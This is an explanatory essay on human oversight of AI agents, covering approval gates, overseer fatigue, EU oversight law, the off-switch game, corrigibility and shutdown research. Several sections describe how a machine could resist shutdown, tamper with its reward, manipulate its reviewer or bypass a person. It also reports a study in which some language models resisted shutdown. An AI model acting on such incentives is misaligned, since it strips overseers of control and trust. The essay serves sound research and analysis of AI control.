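Anthropic compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the kind of work they were doing may explain part of the difference.

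People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each step but interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki reports that full automatic approval rose from 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. These users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. The rise in interruptions doesn't show that they catch more errors, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it runs and has less need to interrupt.

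Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

### How much work lies between two checks

An agent can do a lot of work without interruption. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Someone who spends an hour reviewing the result of a 27-hour task spends less than 4% of the time a skilled person would have needed to do it.

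Zhu and Cai caution that a time horizon is not the time for which an agent can safely work unattended. A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of T hours is then

P = 0.5^(T/27)

This gives a success rate of 90% for tasks of about 4 hours and 99% for tasks of about 24 minutes. Real agents may not follow this curve, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when mistakes are serious enough to require a higher success rate.

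Checking the agent's work along the way can recover some of the lost reliability. In the same model, the agent makes a mistake in about 2.5% of its hours of work. If a person checks after every hour's worth of work, catches 90% of the mistakes and has them corrected, the chance of completing the 27-hour task rises from 50% to 93%. If the person catches only 13.6% of the mistakes, the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, the chance rises to only 55%.

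The horizon may also be much shorter in ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that its human completion times are those expected of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons the two companies observed. If Naam is right, agents on messy projects need checking after much less work than the 27-hour figure suggests.

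### The task layer and the oversight layer

When an agent can do days of work between checks, having one person approve its work is not enough oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who use it and the rules of the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the people responsible for reducing the risks of that work, their goals and tools, and an organisation that gives them time and authority.

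Overseers monitor the task layer, compare what they find with their goals, and intervene if necessary. They then watch the effect of the intervention. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a control loop around the task, which makes it an outer loop. They divide it further by what each overseer can change. In the shop, the layers might work like this:

| Part of the oversight layer | Who acts | What they might do |
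|---|---|---|
| Real-time | An employee watching this job | Stop the deletion |
| Systemic | A developer who studies many jobs | Make the tool accept only periods with a unit, such as "24 months" |
| Compliance | A data protection officer | Require a backup before any mass deletion |

Human oversight of a software agent succeeds only if the overseer has the relevant information, notices it, interprets it correctly, is able to act, and has an effective action available. Different failures need different fixes. Suppose an employee is supervising an agent that is about to delete accounts. If the screen doesn't show how many accounts will be deleted, training the employee to be more alert won't help. If the screen shows the number but the deletion takes one second, a better display won't help either, unless the agent also waits for approval.

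Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people notice gaps when they analyze a system on paper, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm.

The layers describe roles, so one person can belong to both, as is usually the case with software agents. This creates a conflict when, for example, a manager who wants the accounts cleaned up by lunchtime is also the person who should slow the agent down.

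*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) argues that more of the oversight of agents needs to happen before they start. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she reviews only overall patterns, she may discover a breach of confidence only after it has happened.

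Instead, she gives the agent rules, values and conditions for escalation. She might forbid it to discuss unpublished results and require it to ask before answering a journalist. The agent then works alone within those terms, and she later inspects its logs and reasons and revises the rules. A human assistant would learn much of this through training and conversation, but Baum and colleagues argue that she can't rely on an agent to do so and must state it explicitly.

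The arrangement can fail if she chooses the wrong rules, the system translates them badly, the agent breaks them, or the inspection misses the problem. Escalation can also fail, because an agent won't ask about a message it doesn't recognise as sensitive. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes showed the same weakness.

Baum and colleagues also say that the head of the group must answer for the outcome, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They mean that she owes the people affected an explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying she deserves blame.

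### Whether agents wear out their overseers

All these arrangements depend on the overseer remaining able to judge the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents erodes this ability: "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents and add a problem that industrial automation did not have.

Mitchell and colleagues begin by arguing that an agent produces reasoning, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The shop's plan was a poor proxy because the error arose after the manager had read it.

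People who take such shortcuts engage less with the work and gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. A new problem arises because companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified summaries, which make the next overseer even less likely to look closely.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's test supports the claim about inattentive approval. The claim about lost skill rests largely on studies of people who used AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays. The evidence for lasting skill loss among doctors is weak. The training loop is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and present no measurements of it.

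The proposed remedies are for both the companies that build agents and those that use them. One is to have overseers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. For example, a manager who had written down "about 3,000 accounts" would notice at once that the agent's figure of 38,000 was wrong. Other remedies save overseers' attention. The agent can group related actions into one batch and ask people only about decisions that need their judgement, while software checks the rest.

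Employers can also plant known errors in the agent's output, as airports do with images of weapons, and give overseers a break or a different task when they miss one. Employers can track whether overseers spend less time on each review as the work gets harder. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that overseers may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. They also recommend regular practice without AI, shifts for long jobs, and overseers who gain nothing from approving the work.

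Breaks and planted errors work even when the overseer is too tired to notice a decline. Added friction is riskier. The software company Gusto adopted Anthropic's classifier because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards switching the checks off entirely. Making people stop and think is useful at a few important decisions, but doing so at every command will probably push them towards switching off that check too.

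Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Experienced Claude Code users do seem to have adapted by interrupting more, though it isn't clear how well this works.

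Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that people rarely read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can fix an exhausting work schedule. Anthropic's results support the objection more than this reply does, since an automatic check caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the test is weaker evidence about mistakes that only someone who knows the business would recognise.

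The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are properly aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that users want conflicting things, and that a system trained on careless approvals would inherit their faults. Alignment would not have prevented the error in the shop's accounts either, because the agent was trying to do what the manager asked and got the unit wrong.

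### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

People who review an agent's work afterwards don't have to keep pace with it, but they can still lose interest. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

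The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and one said they "don't know whether it helps". The assistant's goal was also unclear. One tutor saw a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another. In control terms, the tutors had no agreed setpoint. Their feedback loop was also almost open, because the course used their feedback to change the assistant only once, in week 9, when the tutors' software also gained five new features.

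| Change | What tutors reported |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | More control and more interesting work |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | A sense of community |
| Button to save a conversation for later | Easier to discuss difficult cases |
| Comments on their feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Messages to students | A more direct way to help |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions | A clearer purpose, but continued doubt about their effect |

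After the changes, all but one of the tutors rated their own mastery higher, and the other's rating stayed the same. Ratings of connection with other people stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, even though the tutors praised the sharing page. These ratings are only suggestive, because the study had eight participants and no comparison group, and the end of term was approaching. Faas and colleagues studied how the work felt and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so the study can't show that more satisfying oversight is more effective.

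The conclusion about the limits of design is still convincing. A filter can make reading logs less dull, but it can't show tutors the effect of their feedback if the feedback has no effect. The course would have had to update the assistant more often and tell the tutors what had changed.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse what the system does.

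The duty applies to systems with high-risk uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would therefore normally fall under Article 14, while one that tidies a shop's customer list would not.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July that postponed it, as the law firm Cooley explains. Another law firm, VdA, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

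Critics doubt that such duties make people safer. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do the job that oversight rules assign them, so the rules give false reassurance and can legitimise the use of faulty algorithms. Gaube and colleagues also worry that oversight may become symbolic and create an illusion of control. They cite Madeleine Clare Elish's argument that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. In the Tempe case, only the safety operator faced charges.

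Article 14 anticipates part of this criticism by requiring effective oversight and mentioning over-reliance. Baum and colleagues think rules set before an agent starts could count towards effective oversight, so the law need not require a person to approve every step. Faas and colleagues go further and hold that an approval step provides no oversight if the person approves as a matter of routine.

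It is hard to prove whether a company's oversight is effective. Gaube and colleagues note that regulators lack clear tests for compliance. A company can show that it has a trained employee, a dashboard and a complete record of approvals, but the record looks the same whether or not the employee read each request. Planting errors in the requests and counting how many the overseers catch would help show whether they are checking. If they caught only 14%, the company could not credibly claim that its oversight was effective.

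## When a machine should defer to a person

An approval gate makes an AI agent wait for a person, but someone first has to decide which actions justify the delay. Asking helps if the person knows something the machine doesn't, but it takes time, and the person may give the wrong answer.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to keep running even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, because it can't reach the goal once someone turns it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such a machine would leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

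- Act at once without consulting the person, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and let the person decide. The result is U if the person allows it and 0 if they switch the robot off.

Without the person, the robot's best choice is to act if the average value, E[U], is positive and to switch itself off otherwise. A perfect judge allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring gains

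E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because in every case a perfect judge does at least as well as a choice made in advance.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. A machine that acts alone gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If it defers to a person with perfect judgment, the person blocks the bad cases and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Deferring gains 4 points on average, which equals the expected harm the person prevents.

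Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a perfect judge is worth the smaller of the possible benefit and the possible harm, each multiplied by its probability. Here these are 8 and 4, so the judge is worth 4. If the chance of harm were only 1%, the judge would be worth 0.2, and the robot would hardly need to ask. But if the robot had a 1% chance of losing 2,000 points, it would do best to switch itself off when nobody was available, and asking would be worth 9.9.

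### Judges who make mistakes

If the person is right with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

0.8 × 10p − 0.2 × 20(1 − p) = 12p − 4

This is more than 4 only if p exceeds 2/3. If asking takes away 1 point, p must exceed 3/4. Flip-Team's threshold for a worthwhile override similarly comes from comparing the downside with the likelihood of success.

A single figure for accuracy can mislead, however. Someone who approves everything is right 80% of the time in this example, which is above both thresholds, but the result is the same 4 points as without them. It is better to measure two things: g, the share of good actions that the person approves, and b, the share of bad actions that they block. Before any cost of asking, deferring gains

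8g + 4b − 8

A person who wrongly refuses one good action in ten has to block more than 20% of the bad ones before asking is worthwhile.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a judge who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that this person allows an action is

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable judge. With β at 10, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring gains 1.4 points. With β at 20, it loses 0.1. The model is probably too kind to tired reviewers, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a command that was clearly dangerous.

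*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the machine should not defer: a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a machine to ignore a competent adult whom it wrongly rated as unreliable.

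### Haste, fatigue and volume

How accurate people are depends partly on how much the machine asks of them. Suppose that one person reviews requests for an hour, and that their accuracy rises with the time t spent on each request, in minutes, as

p = 1 − 0.5e^(−t/2)

With no time at all, they are guessing. If every request concerns an action like the one above, the results are as follows.

| Requests per hour | Time for each | Accuracy | Gain per request | Gain per hour |
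|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 min | 98% | 3.7 | 37 |
| 25 | 2.4 min | 85% | 2.2 | 55 |
| 60 | 1 min | 70% | 0.4 | 22 |
| 120 | 30 s | 61% | −0.7 | −81 |

The curve is invented, but the same pattern will appear whenever a person's attention is limited and hurried answers are bad enough. An agent that takes 120 such actions an hour does better to ask about 25 of them and take the other 95 alone than to ask about them all. It does better still if it can pick the 25 with the most at stake. In deciding whether to ask a question, the agent should therefore consider how much it will worsen the person's other answers.

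Fatigue has a similar effect. Anthropic found that reviewers' refusal rate fell from 17% early in a session to 5% late in the session. If reviewers approve every good action, those rates give gains of 0.68 and 0.20 points per question. If asking a question deducts half a point, it would be worth asking at the start of the session but not at the end.

Delay can also outweigh good judgement, as it did for the Electric Elves. If each minute of delay loses 1 point, a 5-minute wait loses more than the 4 points that even a perfect judge is worth here.

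None of this is a reason to remove the off switch. In the game, acting without asking and disabling the switch count as the same move because both bypass the person. In practice, a machine can act without asking while a person on the loop can still stop it.

### Certainty, wrong models and influence

The robot in the game defers because it is uncertain, so it has less reason to defer as it learns, and with no uncertainty it defers only to a judge who never errs. Suppose its belief about U follows a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, the same mean and spread as in the example. A perfect judge is worth 3.1 points. If learning narrows the standard deviation to 6, the judge is worth 0.9, and at 2, only 0.02. If asking loses the robot 1 point, it would stop deferring before the standard deviation had halved.

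This does little harm if the robot has learned correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. A robot made more doubtful than the evidence justifies would keep deferring but would be less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The advice is hard to follow when the machine's model of human values is wrong. If the robot puts the chance of a good result at 99% when it is really 80%, it calculates that consulting a perfect judge is worth 0.2 points, so it won't give up 1 point to do so, although the consultation would be worth 4. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a more extreme example. Programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by saying they are dissatisfied. The machine is uncertain whether opiates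 or stimulants satisfy people more, so it investigates. It would still resist being turned off, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether drugging people is wrong.

A machine may also influence the person judging it. If the same overconfident robot is reviewed by a person who is right 70% of the time, it estimates that honest review will yield 6.9 points and that persuading the person to approve everything will yield 9.7. Honest review actually yields 4.4 points and automatic approval 4.0, so the robot has a reason to apply pressure that makes the result worse. Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception to prevent this only gives the machine a reason to look for kinds of influence that the programmers' definition of deception misses.

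An accurate and honest machine can also have a reason to bypass the person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who cannot see everything. Suppose the person thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20. The average is −5, so a rational person refuses it. The robot has run a test showing that the action is worth +10, but the person cannot check the test. Deferring yields 0 and acting yields 10, so the robot does better by bypassing the person, even though they share a goal and neither has made a mistake. Giving the person a way to verify the test would remove the conflict.

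### Corrigibility

In the off-switch game, the machine defers only if it calculates that deferring is better. Soares and colleagues wanted machines that accept correction whatever they calculate. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. A corrigible system should also repair its safety measures, or at least report when they break, and any new system it builds should be corrigible.

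The simplest case is a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the machine earns its usual score for doing its job. If someone presses it, the machine earns a reward c for shutting down, and c is difficult to choose.

Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing its job and c points for being shut down, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the machine leaves the button alone, its expected score is 7 + 0.3c. It could instead give up 1 point of its work to block the button, which yields 9. This is better than leaving the button alone if c is below 6.7. It could also give up 1 point to behave so alarmingly that the chance of a press rises to 90%, which yields 0.9 + 0.9c. This is better than leaving the button alone if c is above 10.2. Soares and colleagues prove that the same two problems arise in general. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the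 machine has a reason to prevent shutdown, and if it is too high, the machine has a reason to provoke it, perhaps by deliberately doing harm.

If c is 10, the same as for finishing the job, the machine gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, a property called utility indifference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person who watches an AI and keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would have a reason to seize the detonator or control the person, but an indifferent one would not.

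However, a machine that gains nothing from the button also has no incentive to maintain it. If a wire comes loose, even a small effort to repair it does nothing to advance the machine's goals. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements. They also warned against simply restraining a machine that still has incentives to resist, which they compared to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread.

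### Safe interruptibility

Machines that learn by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains while the robot is outside, and a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes therefore averages 0.5, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed which job it prefers.

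Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, rather than as an event in its environment. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, which leaves it no reason to avoid the button.

Some learning methods already have this property. Suppose that a robot has just earned 1 point and the best next action is worth 10, but an interruption forces it to take one worth 2. If it counts the next step at 90% of its value, two common methods update their estimates of the last action towards different figures:

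Q-learning: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

Sarsa: 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

Q-learning learns from the best available action, so interruptions don't affect what it learns. Sarsa learns from the action the robot took, so it learns that places where people interrupt it are bad. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

The proof for Q-learning covers a finite world in which the robot can always return to any earlier situation, which excludes irreversible accidents. It also requires that the button sometimes have no effect early in training so that the robot can explore, which nobody would accept in the emergency stop of a dangerous machine. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the task correctly, but corrigibility matters most when they have not.

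### Formal results since 2024

In a 2026 study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites that study, offers a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single reward cannot satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a class of settings in which the machine can shut down or tamper with its own reward. Suppose that ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts for 90% of the one before. Continuing to work is then worth at most 10, and shutting down is worth 0. Tampering is worth more than 18, because it raises every later reward above 2. A larger reward for shutdown would not help, because the theorem assumes that tampering yields more than twice the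 highest ordinary reward. The result is a serious obstacle for single-reward designs, but it applies only to machines that can reach their reward signal and that value the altered reward as much as the original.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires a machine to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, and neither to prevent nor to cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, since a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. It also limits the duty to shut down to specified circumstances. That limit makes sense for physical machines, because shutting down can be dangerous. A car that shut down on a railway crossing would be in danger, so it should reach a fallback state first. The off-switch game leaves out this risk because it treats being off as harmless and assigns it a value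 of zero.

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes making shutdown the machine's goal. If it escaped human control, it would then turn itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues object that the machine might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it looks.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts a machine as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down, even if it first delays or improperly influences the decision. A machine that stalled for an hour would meet this definition but would be no use to someone who needed it to stop at once. The paper acknowledges that a stricter definition avoids this weakness.

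### Microsoft's draft code and the limits of obedience

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) adds that a model may not hide its actions from human auditors and must stop autonomous work at an agreed point unless someone renews its authorisation. It must also fail a task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

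Like corrigibility, this rule applies whatever the machine calculates, and it can make results worse. If the person's answers are no better than a coin toss, deferring in the running example yields 2 points instead of 4. But if the machine's model is wrong and the action is good only 40% of the time, acting yields −8 and deferring −4. With these figures, always deferring is better on average if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the model is wrong. Doubt about the machine can therefore be a reason to adopt such a rule, even when the person is a poor judge.

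The argument for accepting shutdown is stronger than the argument for obeying every order. A machine that has been shut down takes no further action, whereas a strictly obedient one carries out even mistaken or abusive orders. If the manager of the online shop told a perfectly obedient agent to delete the records of the manager's own fraud, it would do so, while a human employee might refuse.

Microsoft's draft AI code takes precedence over the policies of the businesses that deploy a model, and those policies take precedence over users' wishes. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes red lines that neither businesses nor users can override, including bans on assisting cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A model may refuse to act but must not resist when an authorised person stops it.

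The remaining risk comes from the people authorised to correct the model. Correction includes modifying the model, so someone with enough authority or a stolen password could remove its red lines, and the model would have to let them. No rule about the model's behaviour can prevent this, but the company could require two people to approve such a change and have an outsider inspect the record.

Hennis notes that the draft covers only Microsoft's own models, not others the company hosts, and that Microsoft does not yet use it in training. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027.
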